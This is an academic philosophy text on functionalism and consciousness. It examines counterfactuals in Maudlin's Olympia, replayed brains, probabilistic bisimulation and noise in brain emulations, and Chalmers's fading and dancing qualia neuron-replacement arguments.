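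Klein's approach allows dispositions to matter as long as they belong to the working parts. A salt crystal that stays dry is soluble because of its present structure, and a working gate's present structure likewise makes it true that different inputs would change its output. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle instead attributes Maudlin's mistake to confusing an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations, and thinks a computational theory of consciousness remains possible.

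Kanai and Ma include a similar condition in their account of when one system realizes another's organization. They count a possible transition as preserved only if the component that carries it helps produce the current state in the actual run. In their exclusive-or machine, the register y is in use at every tick and would also carry the effects of a different value, so its alternatives count. The condition excludes a player that stores one sequence of outputs, because it has no alternatives to preserve, and Olympia, because its alternatives depend on idle machinery.

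In applying the rule to Olympia, they mistakenly describe the arm as the idle component, which we could remove without affecting the present dynamics. The arm in fact drives the present dynamics, and the copies of Klara are idle. The rule still excludes Olympia once we correct this. More seriously, the rule does not seem to follow from their definition of an intrinsic partition, as they suggest it does. That definition requires interventions to have systematic effects. If we raise the water in the fifth trough, the fifth copy of Klara starts, and the same holds for every other trough. The idle machinery therefore responds systematically to interventions, so excluding it takes an additional premise about activity.

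### Silent neurons and unused branches

At any given moment, many parts of a brain do nothing noticeable. Suppose neuron T fires because of signals from several other neurons. Neuron S also connects to T and would have stopped T from firing if the scene had been brighter, but S stays silent. There are two ways to decide whether S helps produce the present state.

One test is to remove S and check whether T's firing changes. It doesn't, so S is idle and its alternatives do not count. By this test, we could remove every silent neuron from a brain without changing its causal organization, although the brain would behave abnormally once the scene changed.

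The other test is to ask what would have happened if S had fired. T would have stayed silent, so T's firing depends partly on S's silence. By this test S counts, but so does Olympia's idle machinery. If a float had moved, a copy of Klara would have started and the arm would have stopped, so the arm's motion depends partly on the copies staying idle.

A supporter of the rule might say that silent neurons, unlike gears hanging in the air, are not really idle, since they maintain a voltage and often receive signals too weak to make them fire. But the organization would then depend on activity that has no effect on any other neuron, which is an odd thing for a functionalist to require. The rule would also treat machines that behave alike differently. When the exclusive-or machine starts with both bits at 0 and receives only zeros, both bits stay at 0. A register on a clock writes the same 0 again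 at every tick, while a relay that moves only when its value changes does nothing. Under the rule, y's alternatives would count in the register but perhaps not in the relay.

An ordinary conditional circuit raises the same problem. Suppose a circuit passes on signal p when a control signal s is 0, and signal q when s is 1. One gate handles p, another handles q, and a third combines their results. While s stays at 0, the gate for q always sends a 0 to the third gate. The gate for q is a standard part of such a circuit, not an addition meant to supply missing counterfactuals. In one version, this gate always has power, and in another, a switch cuts its power until s becomes 1. The rule apparently counts the alternative in the first version but not in the second. If such circuits made up a conscious system, saving power this way could change the system's organization without changing any signal.

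The length of the run matters too. If s alternates between 0 and 1, one gate is idle during any single tick, but both are active over any two consecutive ticks. If we choose a longer period, such as an hour, whether a gate counts toward the organization at noon may depend on whether the machine uses it at 12:01.

Olympia is in some ways a long chain of conditional circuits. Each float checks a trough, and the unused branch is an entire copy of Klara. Olympia differs from an ordinary conditional in the branch that does run, because the gate for p responds to p, while the arm responds to nothing in the troughs. A functionalist can therefore reject Olympia on the grounds that the arm doesn't respond to the troughs, without holding that idle branches never count. This seems better than a general rule against counting idle parts, although it leaves open whether silent neurons count.

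IIT's proponents hold that inactive neurons can contribute to an experience, but inactivated neurons, which cannot fire, do not. For example, suppose two units copy each other and both are off. They stay off forever, but each would turn on if the other had been on, so the pair is integrated and its Φ is above zero. If one unit is instead fixed in the off position, the pair goes through exactly the same states, but the fixed unit no longer depends on its partner. Cutting the partner's influence on it makes no difference, so Φ is zero.

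On this view, an experience does not depend only on present activity, and proponents accept that a cortex whose neurons were all silent but able to fire could still support one. Like Chalmers, they reject Maudlin's supervenience claim. Reports could not test this prediction, because inactivating only neurons that would have stayed silent anyway would not change what the person says.

### Replaying a recorded brain

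Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, describe an experiment in which every neuron repeats its earlier activity but the neurons no longer control one another. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while experimenters record every action potential in the brain. They then change the brain in three steps and ask at each one whether the participant still sees green.

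In Step 1, the experimenters play the recording back into every neuron with a voltage clamp, a device that injects whatever current is needed to hold a neuron at a chosen voltage. The clamp overrides all other influences. If neuron a originally caused neuron b to fire, both still fire at the same times, but the clamp now causes both to fire. The motor neurons also repeat their activity, so the participant presses the button. In Step 2, light blocks every synapse, which doesn't change the firing. In Step 3, surgeons remove the visual cortex, and the replay continues in both the removed cortex and the rest of the brain. Repeating this step would eventually scatter the brain's neurons, all still firing at the recorded times.

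Gidon and colleagues use the steps to compare theories:

| Theory | Where the participant would lose consciousness |
|---|---|
| IIT | Step 1, because the neurons no longer affect one another |
| Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field | Possibly Step 3, because surgery may alter the field |
| Recurrent processing, global workspace and higher-order theories | Perhaps never, unless they add an assumption |

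The last row depends on reading these theories as claims about patterns of firing. Global broadcasting is usually supposed to make information available to many processes in the brain. During the replay, the signals arrive, but no process can use them, because the recording determines what each neuron does. If broadcasting includes the ability of other processes to respond, it ends at Step 1. The organization that Chalmers's principle refers to is also lost at Step 1, because a clamped neuron's next state no longer depends on the other neurons. The principle then gives no reason to expect the original experience, though this doesn't prove that the participant is unconscious.

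Maudlin would not defend the replayed brain either. He discusses an older story by Arnold Zuboff in which cartridges stimulate neurons that have lost their connections, and calls its notion of a pattern of activity too weak. These neurons no longer have any functional roles. Maudlin thinks that both the dispositions of the parts and the active causal connections between them matter, and that physical activity must directly support any counterfactuals a theory of mind requires. His supervenience claim also does not apply to an ordinary replay, because the clamps inject currents that were absent during the recording.

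We can remove that difference. Suppose the brain is deterministic, the participant starts in the same state as in the recording, and the same green light appears. Every neuron would then repeat its activity unaided. Each voltage would already be correct, so the clamps would inject no current. But if any neuron had started to do something else, its clamp would have corrected it. Like Olympia's frozen copies, the clamps are idle machinery, but they remove alternatives instead of supplying them.

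Maudlin's supervenience claim implies that the participant still sees green, because the idle clamps add no activity. Someone who requires every transition to match must say that the organization has changed. IIT seems to imply that the experience has gone, since the neurons can no longer affect one another. On Kanai and Ma's rule, we should probably ignore the clamps and count the working neurons, which still cause each other's firing and retain their own dispositions. This verdict seems the most plausible, because it is hard to believe that an idle device could end an experience, though easy to believe that a device driving every neuron could.

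### How many alternatives must match

A functionalist could compare systems only along their actual runs, along the actual runs and nearby alternatives, or on all inputs. For a shift register that starts in A and receives only zeros, we can measure nearness by the number of inputs that differ. The actual run uses one transition. Allowing up to one changed input raises the total to four, two raises it to seven, and three raises it to all eight. The eighth transition, from D back to D, needs three 1s in a row.

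Whether we count unused transitions affects which systems preserve the original's organization when we compare whole states. The last column covers all inputs but counts only alternatives that working parts implement.

| System | Actual run only | Nearby alternatives | All inputs | All inputs, working parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock mapped onto a recorded run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brain under ordinary replay | Yes | No | No | No |
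| Olympia with sound chains | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Olympia with rusted chains | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brain missing an idle connection that only a very unusual input would use | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If only the actual run has to match, organization is almost worthless as a basis for experience, because Putnam's recipe works and a register that receives only zeros matches a stone. We could also require each state to cause the next, which excludes the rock and the replayed brain. But on many accounts, including the one by David Lewis that Putnam discussed, causation depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the causal requirement makes the alternatives matter again.

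Including nearby alternatives avoids these results and explains why losing a connection that almost nothing would use need not matter. However, it requires a measure of similarity, which Chalmers deliberately avoided. Counting changed inputs works for a register, but there is no obvious way to decide whether a redder square is a nearer alternative to what someone now sees than a sudden noise. Including nearby alternatives also leaves the problem of Olympia unsolved, because a difference in one trough is a near alternative and an idle copy of Klara is still what handles it.

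If two automata must match on all inputs, the definitions of isomorphism, bisimulation and causal abstraction stay the same and don't depend on which run takes place. Anyone who defends this requirement must accept that the metal plates and rusted chains could end Olympia's toothache. The requirement also needs some limit, because a brain and its silicon copy would respond differently to an extreme input such as a blow to the head.

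Counting only the parts in use gives the most plausible verdicts on these cases, but it compares machines during particular periods, whereas the relations in automata theory hold between machines regardless of period. Two machines could have the same organization while they receive one input and different organizations while they receive another. The answer for either period would also depend on how long a part can go unused before it counts as idle.

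## Random systems and deterministic copies of them

In most of the machines compared so far, the state and input determine what happens next, even for combinations that never occur. Chalmers builds this into his account of implementation, which requires one state to "reliably" cause another. But *Modeling the Mind* (2015) notes that synapses release transmitter partly at random, so two brains in the same neural state may do different things. Chalmers says simple changes to his definition would cover probabilistic automata, whose rules give the probability of each next state. We then need to know when two such automata have the same organization, and whether a deterministic computer can have the organization of a noisy brain.

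### Matching the probabilities

Ordinary bisimulation ignores how likely each step is. Suppose two versions of the settled drinks machine choose the drink when they take the coin, but one chooses tea half the time and the other nine times in ten. Each can match every step of the other, so they are bisimilar.

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, introduced a finer relation, probabilistic bisimulation. Blute, Desharnais and colleagues (1997), in *Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, state it for machines with a set of states and a set of labels, which are the actions through which the machine interacts with its surroundings. For each label, a state either refuses the action or moves to other states with probabilities that add up to 1. An equivalence relation that sorts the states into classes is a probabilistic bisimulation if,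 for any two states s and t in the same class, every label and every class A,

total probability of moving from s into A = total probability of moving from t into A.

Two states are probabilistically bisimilar if some relation of this kind puts them in the same class. To compare two machines, we pool their states and look for such a relation on the combined set.

The condition compares the total probability of entering each group of states that behave alike. If one drinks machine enters its only tea state with probability 1/2, and another enters each of two tea states that behave alike with probability 1/4, the totals agree. According to Blute and colleagues, Larsen and Skou also proved that two processes are probabilistically bisimilar exactly when they give the same results on all tests of a certain kind.

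If there is only one label and every state accepts it, the condition is the one for a lumpable partition of a Markov chain, and the classes are the blocks. Adding labels makes the condition stricter, because the totals must agree for each action separately and a state that accepts an action cannot share a class with one that refuses it. Suppose we add a button to the three-state chain that works only in state c. States a and b can still merge, but neither can merge with c, which rules out the useless partition with all three states in one block.

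Blute and colleagues extend the relation to quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. Any exact value then usually has probability zero, so we must compare the probabilities of ranges of values. In one of their examples, the state is the pressure in a chemical tank. Operators can inject gas unless the pressure is above an upper limit, and pump it out unless the pressure is below a lower one. The three blocks of low, middle and high pressure are normally not lumpable, because the chance of crossing a limit depends on the exact pressure. The same problem arises if we describe a neuron only as above or below its firing threshold.

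### One coin, two rules

Two machines can have the same transition probabilities and still work differently. Suppose each stores one bit, X, and tosses a fair coin, U, at every tick. The first uses the flip rule, where the next X is X XOR U, so the bit changes whenever the coin gives 1. The second uses the overwrite rule, where the next X is U.

| X now | Coin | Next X, flip rule | Next X, overwrite rule |
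|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under either rule, the next X is 1 with probability 1/2, whatever X is now. The two machines have the same transition probabilities, so they are isomorphic and probabilistically bisimilar. Setting X from outside does not distinguish them, because the next X is still 1 with probability 1/2.

The difference appears only if we hold the toss fixed. If X is 0 and the coin gives 1, X becomes 1 under both rules. If X had been 1 with the same toss, the flip rule would have given 0 and the overwrite rule would still have given 1. Two copies that start with different bits and get the same tosses stay different forever under the flip rule, but agree after one tick under the overwrite rule.

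It is not obvious whether this is part of a machine's organization. A causal model that includes the coin has an arrow from X to the next X under the flip rule only, while a model that lists only probabilities has no such arrow for either machine. Kanai and Ma work out their theory of realization only for deterministic systems, and suggest that a probability distribution could replace the next state when randomness is essential. The two machines would then be equivalent unless an intervention could set the coin.

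I think the answer depends on whether the coin is a separate part of the system. If it is a relay or a neuron with its own state, someone could hold it at 0. The bit would then keep its value under the flip rule and become 0 under the overwrite rule. Anyone who thinks that the arrangement of parts matters should count this difference under intervention. But if the bit's next value is irreducibly random and no separate event plays the role of the coin, there is no toss to hold fixed, and the two rules describe the same table of transition probabilities.

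Randomness also complicates matching systems part by part. Suppose a fair coin flip sets each of two bits at every tick. If each bit has its own coin, all four patterns are equally likely, but if they share a coin, the bits always agree. Each bit is 1 half the time in both cases, so a separate probability for each bit would not distinguish them. A probabilistic combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) therefore has to give the joint probabilities of its components' next values.

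### An emulation with a seed

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a system's internal causal dynamics as well as its outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, makes the same distinction between internal dynamics and outward results, with the dynamics taken at a chosen level of detail. The roadmap's strict version requires the emulation to follow the same next-state rule as the original system once the states of one are translated one-to-one into states of the other. The two are then globally isomorphic, except that their outputs and starting states may differ within some tolerance.

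A noisy brain has no deterministic next-state rule to copy. The roadmap proposes adding noise from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting string, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random.

A small generator that remembers its last three bits, and makes each new bit the XOR of the two oldest, shows how this affects the match. Starting from 0, 0, 1, it produces 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and then repeats. If these bits replace the coin in the overwrite machine, X takes their values in order. In every seven ticks, X goes from 0 to 1 twice and from 0 to 0 once. The same value of X has different successors at different times because the next value depends on the generator's three bits, which are also part of the machine's full state.

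No exact relation defined so far holds between this machine and the random one, however large the generator is. The map that drops the generator's state is not a homomorphism, because X alone doesn't determine the next X. Probabilistic bisimulation fails too, because the random machine moves to 1 with probability 1/2, while each full state of the emulation moves to 1 with probability 0 or 1.

The emulation can produce a sequence that is hard to distinguish from a random one. If someone picks a generator's seed by tossing real coins, a short stretch of its output can be perfectly random, but a long one can't. A generator with 128 bits of memory can produce at most 2¹²⁸ sequences, while 1,000 coin tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible results. An observer with unlimited time could list the generator's sequences and check whether a given sequence was among them, but observers with less time might have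 no practical test.

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) quotes a definition on which a phenomenon is pseudorandom if the class of observers we care about cannot distinguish it from a random one. The paper mentions generators that meet this definition for computers with limited memory. It also cites a proof that an infinite sequence appears random to every finite-state machine exactly when it is "∞-distributed", meaning that every finite pattern occurs in it as often as chance predicts. No finite generator can produce such a sequence, because its output eventually repeats and so leaves out most long patterns. A machine big enough to contain a copy of the generator could predict every bit.

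Whether the emulation matches the brain therefore depends on which observers we choose, much as a quotient depends on the interface. One reasonable choice is the emulation's own simulated neurons. They receive the generator's numbers but do nothing that would reveal the pattern in them, so they respond as they would to real noise.

One remaining difference in organization is the source of the noise. If one generator supplies every neuron, all the noise in the emulation has a common cause, just as the two lamps shared a single controller. In a brain, noise at distant synapses presumably arises separately. Someone who wants a part-by-part match could give each neuron its own generator.

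The coin example shows the other difference. An emulation has to combine each random number with a neuron's state by a definite rule, such as flipping or overwriting. We could rerun it with the same seed and a different input, and see exactly what would have happened with the same noise. If the brain's noise is irreducible, there may be no corresponding fact about the brain. Experiments may not reveal the right rule even if there is one. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of emulations to include responses to controlled perturbations, partly because passive recordings often leave a model's parameters undetermined. But an experimenter who could perturb X and not the coin would never learn which rule the machine followed.

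### Whether the chance has to be real

The view that noise is irrelevant to experience, and that a copy can therefore omit it, is hard to defend because noise can make one part of a system depend on another. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and a faint signal supplies 8. Without noise the neuron never fires, so its state does not depend on the signal. If we add noise that is equally likely to take any value from −5 to 5, the neuron fires 30% of the time when the signal is present and never when it is absent. Engineers call this kind of effect stochastic resonance, and the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap reports that experimenters have found it in sensory receptors. Deleting the noise would remove a causal link, so a functionalist has a reason to keep it.

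This doesn't mean that the source of the noise matters. According to the roadmap, pseudorandom noise should work just as well if it takes long enough to repeat. A generator with 128 bits of memory can produce up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ draws before repeating, which would take more than ten trillion years at a billion billion draws per second. *Modeling the Mind* also accepts pseudorandom noise, on the grounds that the relations between a system's patterns matter for consciousness, not the particular patterns.

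These views suggest that experience depends on the probabilities and not on their source. Probabilistic bisimulation would then be the right relation in principle, but the emulation's full states have only transition probabilities of 0 and 1. A functionalist who wants the emulation to qualify has to explain where its other probabilities come from. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023) says that our ignorance of the seed is what lets us treat a generator as random. But the probabilities can't come from that ignorance, because the emulation's experience would presumably stay the same if a technician learned the seed.

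A better answer is to count the generator's possible states. For a given state of the simulated brain, about half of the generator's states might make a neuron fire and half might not. This proportion is a fact about the machine and doesn't depend on what anyone knows, but it gives a probability only if all the generator's states have equal weight. The heads-and-tails process had a similar limitation, since it looked like a fair coin only for some starting probabilities.

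Brains may depend on the same kind of assumption. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* holds that only quantum systems are genuinely random. If so, neural noise is also deterministic to the extent that it comes from the classical jostling of molecules, and the neural description leaves out its details. In that case the brain, like the emulation, has hidden states that determine what each neuron does, and neither is exactly a random machine.

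Others think that physical noise cannot be replaced so easily. *Neuronal noise as a physical resource for human cognition* (2014) argues that thermal noise is essential to the brain, so a deterministic machine will not fully emulate the brain's cognitive functions. *Quantum Mechanics and Algorithmic Randomness* argues that no hidden random-number generator could produce the outcomes of quantum measurements without violating local causality. It concludes that no digital computer can simulate the brain faithfully if quantum processes play a significant role there.

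The roadmap objects to quantum theories of mind because quantum states in neurons would break down about ten billion times faster than neural activity. This is evidence against brains performing quantum computations, but their noise could still be fundamentally random. *Neuronal noise as a physical resource for human cognition* treats the breakdown as the source of that randomness.

Both papers' arguments concern whether a computer can reproduce the brain's activity, so neither shows that experience requires real chance. An emulation could also simply be connected to a physical source of noise. The roadmap suggests a quantum device, and *Neuronal noise as a physical resource for human cognition* recommends noise from the computer's own hardware.

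The remedy makes it easier to see whether real chance could matter in itself. Suppose two emulations use the same kind of quantum device, but one generates each random bit when a neuron needs it, while the other generated all its bits yesterday and now reads them from a disk. Both use real chance, but the present state of the second fixes all its future noise. If experience requires chance at the moment of use, the second emulation lacks the experience even if every neuron receives the same bits at the same times. If stored chance is good enough, I see no clear reason why identical bits from a deterministic generator would not be. I find it much more plausible that all of these emulations have the same experience. Reading stored bits does not turn the run into a replay, because the neurons still respond to one another.

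### Errors smaller than the brain's noise

Chalmers also uses noise to argue that copies need not be exact. He is answering the objection that the mind may depend on continuous quantities or chaotic processes, which a discrete machine cannot follow perfectly. He replies that background noise would wash out any dependence on, say, the tenth decimal place. A discrete simulation may not do exactly what the brain does on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. Chalmers thinks defenders of artificial intelligence need claim no more than this.

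The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap makes a similar argument. Its strict definition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until two copies no longer resemble each other. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so the roadmap suggests a softer standard that requires a model's errors to be smaller than the system's own noise. The model would then be practically indistinguishable from one way the original could have developed.

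This standard requires little precision. According to the roadmap, electrical recordings from brain tissue vary by millivolts, with background noise of tens of microvolts. Storing a range of 10 millivolts in 12 bits gives steps of about 2.4 microvolts, well below the noise.

This argument compares a single error with the noise, but what matters is how the errors combine. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from 10,000 synapses. Each signal has independent random noise with a typical size of 1 unit, and the emulation makes every signal too strong by 0.1 units. The random parts mostly cancel, so the total noise is typically about 100 units (the square root of 10,000). The errors all point the same way and add up to 1,000 units. The total error is therefore ten times the total noise, although the error at each synapse is only a tenth of the noise there, and the emulated neuron may fire when the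 original almost never would.

Each run of this emulation might still be one that the brain could have produced with extraordinary luck. Requiring only that an emulation do what the original might have done is therefore too weak a standard. An emulation that was always gloomier than the original could meet it, as long as the original could have been gloomy.

We can repair the argument by requiring the errors to behave like noise. If they are independent and as often positive as negative, their total is typically about 10 units, which raises the combined noise from 100 units to about 100.5. The emulation then produces outcomes with nearly the same probabilities as the brain, rather than just outcomes the brain could produce. How close the probabilities must be depends on how we measure distances between random systems. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, measured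 by how well a model's predictions match the biological reference. If the brain is noisy, such a measure has to use repeated trials, since even the same brain would not reproduce one of its own recordings exactly. Their report does not cover consciousness.

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, objects that the roadmap treats noise as a limit on precision when it may be useful in itself, since random errors may help neurons explore new connection strengths during learning. He also cites evidence that neural noise is "wild", meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve predicts and each fluctuation can affect others much later. He doubts that a computer could easily imitate this. But a program can make extreme values as common as we like, and it can store earlier fluctuations and use them to generate later ones.

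The long memory is a more serious problem for comparing a brain with its emulation. If a neuron's chance of firing depends on fluctuations from an hour ago, the present neural state does not determine that chance, and a probabilistic bisimulation between neural states would compare the wrong states. The description would have to include whatever in the tissue preserves the effect of those fluctuations. The roadmap similarly rates true randomness as very unlikely to be necessary, but warns that pseudorandom noise might not be enough if the brain's noise contained important "hidden variables".

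Shores also asks what would count as a faithful copy of a slot machine. A copy of its exact physical state would pay out on the same pulls as the original, while a copy of its odds would produce its own unpredictable results. Probabilistic bisimulation requires only the odds to match. A functionalist who accepts this standard can say that a brain and its emulation may start in matching states, receive different noise and soon have different experiences without violating organizational invariance. If the brain hears a faint tone 30% of the time, the emulation should also hear it 30% of the time, but not necessarily on the same occasions.

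## What neuron-replacement arguments require

We can expect a brain and its emulation to hear a faint tone equally often only if the emulation can hear at all. Chalmers argues that it can, using two thought experiments in which silicon chips replace neurons. In each, he supposes that two systems with the same organization differ in experience, and derives something hard to believe. The experiments are meant to show that denying organizational invariance has less plausible consequences than accepting it, though he does not offer either as a proof.

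### Fading qualia

Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they have the same fine-grained organization and are in corresponding states. In one scenario, a person at a basketball game sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache.

1. Suppose the person could have a functional isomorph, Robot, that has silicon chips instead of neurons and no experience at all.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot. Each has one more chip than the last, and every chip does the same local job as the neuron it replaces, so all the systems share one organization.
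3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes at a single step or fades over many.
4. It is implausible that swapping one neuron could end a whole field of vivid experience, since no known basic law of nature has such a break in it.
5. If experience fades instead, some system in the middle, Joe, is still conscious but has only weak experiences, such as pale pink in place of bright red and a twinge in place of the headache.
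6. Joe has the person's organization, and so judges, as the person does, that the red is bright and the headache severe.
7. It is implausible that a conscious, rational being whose thinking works normally could be so mistaken about its own experience.
8. Robot therefore probably does have experiences.

John Searle's version conflicts with step 6. He imagines a patient who realizes that everything is going dark as the chips go in, but hears their own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient could amount to this realization. The remaining neurons do exactly what they would have done anyway, and nobody supposes that the chips alone produce the horror.

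The argument concerns only whether the isomorph has experience. It does not rule out an isomorph that sees blue where the person sees red, because the intermediate systems could see colors between red and blue and still be right about how vivid the colors were and which ones differed.

### Dancing qualia

The other argument covers the kind of experience as well.

1. Suppose a person sees an apple as red while the person's silicon isomorph sees it as blue.
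2. The series between them must contain two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot turn red into blue.
3. Let the person be one of these two. Build the silicon circuit that the other has, install it as a backup beside the person's own neurons, and add a switch that decides which circuit drives the rest of the brain.
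4. Flipping the switch in effect turns the person into the other system, so the person's experience changes noticeably, say from red to blue.
5. The person's organization is just as it would have been without the flip, so the person makes the same judgments and does not judge that anything has changed.
6. It is implausible that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change.
7. Functional isomorphs therefore probably have the same experiences.

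Chalmers keeps the swapped part small because replacing half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier color experience to compare with the new one. The argument also allows tiny differences in experience, such as two dark reds with nine indistinguishable steps between them. Chalmers adds that if large changes in experience could go unnoticed, they might be happening to everyone now, since the molecules in neurons change constantly while the neurons' functions stay the same.

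*Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a stranger case, in which a physical duplicate of someone has, once in its life, the feel of intense pleasure while complaining of pain, and notices nothing odd. Chalmers can accept that this is conceivable, because he means his principle only as a law of nature. In 1995 he found the dancing qualia argument more convincing than the fading qualia argument, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since reversed that ranking.

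### What each replacement preserves

In both arguments, a chip must give the outputs that the neuron would have given for the same inputs, and it must connect to the same neighbors, so the replacement doesn't change which parts depend on which. Each system in the series therefore matches the next part by part. Because this relation is transitive, the first system also matches the last.

The match is looser inside each part. Chalmers requires only that the chip have the right input-output function, so the chip may have more internal states than the neuron, or work differently. It could even look up each response in a table of every possible history of local inputs. The arguments thus use a coarse relation within each neuron (the same outputs) and a fine one between neurons (the same connections). They apply to a hundred billion small lookup tables connected like a brain's neurons, but so far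 they don't address one large table.

Neuron-replacement arguments also don't cover systems that match only as wholes, not part by part. Replacing a flip-flop in the ripple counter with an equivalent device leaves influence between the bits running only one way, so no number of such replacements will produce the feedback tollbooth. The counter could instead be rewired in stages, but its organization would then change along the way, so we could no longer infer that judgments stay the same because the organization does.

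Chalmers extends the series beyond chips by imagining tiny people who replace the neurons one by one. They then take over each other's jobs, keeping a written record of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. The parts are now marks on paper, one per neuron. Unlike swapping in a chip, this routes every influence between two marks through the same person and greatly slows the system. The organization survives only if the marks count as the parts and a full round of updates counts as one step. These are the same choices that let Findlay and colleagues' computer match its target. Chalmers's conclusion applies only if the organization survives, so someone who rejects those choices can accept the rest of his argument.

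### Switching to a minimized twin

The switch in the dancing argument suggests a way to extend the argument to systems that do not match part by part. Suppose a switch decides whether the four-state parity machine or its minimized version, whose two states are Even and Odd, drives the display. When switching to the minimized machine, the operator loads Even if the original is in state a or b, and Odd if it is in c or d. When switching back, the operator can load either of the two original states that correspond to the minimized machine's current state.

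| Input | Original left alone | Switched system | Display in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | a | even |
| 0 | b | b | even |
| 1 | d | d, then switch to Odd | odd |
| 0 | c | Odd | odd |
| 1 | a | Even, then switch to b | even |
| 1 | c | d | odd |
| 0 | d | c | odd |

The switched system ends in c when the original would have been in d, because the twin does not record how many 0s it has received, but the displays of the two systems would never differ.

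In principle, a similar switch could connect the brain of a person looking at an apple to its own minimized twin, and the person's reports would go on as before. If unchanged reports were enough for the dancing qualia argument, it would show that the twin sees red. It would also show that a complete lookup table sees red, if its pointer were set to the entry for the person's history so far.

Step 5 blocks this because it concerns the person's judgments as well as their reports. When the parts match, on any view that ties judging to how a system works, the same judgments follow from the same organization, whereas switching to the twin guarantees only the same reports.

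Ned Block's best-known example gives a reason to think that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on Block's work, describe a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin the same way, picks one at random and types its next line. It would pass as a person in conversation, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster.

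If a table like this makes no judgments, switching to it removes judgment along with experience, so nobody is left who sees blue and takes it for red. Chalmers finds mistaken reports less puzzling in a system without experience, because there is "nobody in there to be wrong". Once someone switches the brain back in, the person will falsely remember watching the apple throughout, but will have had no chance to notice a gap. This need not be bizarre. Mogensen takes seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames, with gaps that go unnoticed because no one is there to notice them.

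A defender of the quotient can reply that to judge that nothing has changed is just to be disposed to say so and act accordingly. The twin has those dispositions, so on this view step 5 holds and the dancing argument applies to lookup tables. The disagreement about whether tables have experiences then becomes one about whether they make judgments. Flipping the switch cannot settle it, because both sides predict the same reports.

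The fading argument is not an easy substitute, because it needs small steps. The parity machine cannot merge a with b while keeping c and d apart, since input 1 sends a to c and b to d, so it has to merge both pairs at once.

An intermediate kind of twin merges only the states that the internal readouts in Kanai and Ma's later construction do not distinguish. Suppose these readouts include the person's judgments. Each readout must correspond to a stable component with the same causal role as the judgment, so writing "judges that it is red" beside the entries of a table would not be enough. A twin that met this condition could lack many of the brain's parts and still make step 5 true. The dancing argument would then support attributing the person's experience to it, subject to Chalmers's worry about replacing too much at once.

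### A region that matches only at its edges

Judgments do not block every extension of the argument. Suppose the backup circuit replaces one region of the visual cortex, and responds to any sequence of signals from the rest of the brain exactly as that region would have. Suppose also that the circuit is a lookup table, or an unfolded network with no loops. Then it does not have the region's organization at the level of neurons.

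Flipping the switch still leaves everything outside the region as it would have been. If the person's judgments about color depend only on what happens outside the region, they stay the same. Anyone who accepts that an attentive person would notice a change of color must then conclude that the color does not change. So the reasoning also supports invariance at levels coarser than neurons. Chalmers may not object, since he leaves room for a coarser level, and Mogensen notes that larger replacements could preserve behavioral capacities and so meet Chalmers's definition of a fine grain. But if the whole brain counts as one part, the same allowance also covers the brain-sized wheel and the complete table.

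Recurrent processing theory ties visual experience to feedback, so its supporters will probably reject the premise about noticing instead. Chalmers could also block the extension by holding that judging a color takes place partly in the replaced region. A lookup table there might then change the judgment even if every signal it sends is correct. This view of judgment is reasonable, but the thought experiment does not establish it.

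### Whether a subject could fail to notice

Both arguments assume that rational beings are generally right about their own experience, but some real people are badly wrong about theirs. People with Anton syndrome have lost their sight but insist that they can see. Others deny that one side of their body is paralyzed, and Block takes them as evidence that beliefs about experience can differ greatly from experience itself. Chalmers replies that such people have impaired reasoning, while Joe's processes work as well as the original person's.

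According to Mogensen, Block answers that, on a natural reading, something is wrong with Joe, because the processes by which he examines his experience are misfiring completely. Anyone who says that Joe must be healthy because his organization is normal is assuming that organization determines what counts as healthy, which is close to the point in dispute. Mogensen agrees that the premise needs a firmer basis but still finds something bizarre in Joe's case.

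The evidence for the premise is also limited. Anyone who doubts that Robot is conscious already thinks that the right organization can produce false reports of experience, and Joe's reports come from the same organization. Chalmers can reply that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious, and that conscious beings are usually reliable about their own experiences. But people have observed this reliability only in beings with brains made of neurons, so extending it to partly silicon brains is a guess, though a reasonable one.

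Mogensen's own objection does not imply that Joe is mistaken about his experience. Suppose an experience is a particular overall pattern of brain activity, just as water is a liquid made of a particular molecule. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it counts as brain activity. Halfway through, there is no fact about whether Joe has the person's original, vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. So Joe never sees pale pink while judging it to be bright red. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers gradually replace with gold. At some stage it is unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else.

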